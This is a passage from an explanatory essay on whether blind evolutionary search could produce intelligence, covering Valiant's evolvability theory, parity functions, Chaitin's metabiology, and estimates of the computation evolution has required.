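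Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process can get close to any of them in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs *n*, such as *n*². Effort that grows as 2ⁿ soon becomes unmanageable.

Some simple rules are evolvable, such as "answer yes if inputs 2, 5 and 9 are all on", at least when all combinations of inputs are equally common. Parity functions, which report whether an odd number of inputs in some chosen set are on, are not evolvable. Any two different parity functions agree in exactly half of all situations, so an organism that uses the wrong set scores 0 even if only one input is wrong, and selection can't favor sets that are closer to the right one. Edmonds's programs did solve a parity problem, but it had only four inputs, which allow 16 possible sets, while a hundred inputs allow about 10³⁰.

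Valiant's result explains precisely why blind search needs rewards for partial progress. It leaves open whether intelligence is more like the simple rules or parity. His model also assumes a fixed ideal, whereas real organisms change each other's environments.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin reached a more encouraging result in a field he calls metabiology, which he describes in *Proving Darwin* (2012). His organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. Each mutation is itself a randomly chosen program that rewrites the organism, and the new version replaces the old one if it outputs a larger number. The target is the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can produce. Chaitin compares how the number of mutations grows with *N* (the last column ignores constant factors):

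| Method | Growth | If *N* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Design, choosing the best mutation each time | *N* | 100 |
| Random mutation with cumulative selection | between *N*² and *N*³ | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Random guessing, starting afresh each time | 2ᴺ | about 10³⁰ |

Cumulative selection is thus much closer to design than to guessing. But some mutants run forever without producing a number, and Alan Turing proved that no program can identify all such cases. Chaitin therefore gives his model an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will stop. He counts mutations but not the oracle's work, so his figures don't show how long a real computer would take.

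### Possible, but at what price?

Biological evolution proves that a process without foresight can produce intelligence. It does not give a useful upper bound on the computation required, because the 10⁴¹ estimate leaves out the environment and any planets where evolution failed, and it is unknown how much of the computation could be avoided. Because the requirement is so uncertain, the failure of digital organisms to become intelligent is little evidence against the argument. Each Avida population in the EQU experiments had about 58 million births, while Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on earth.
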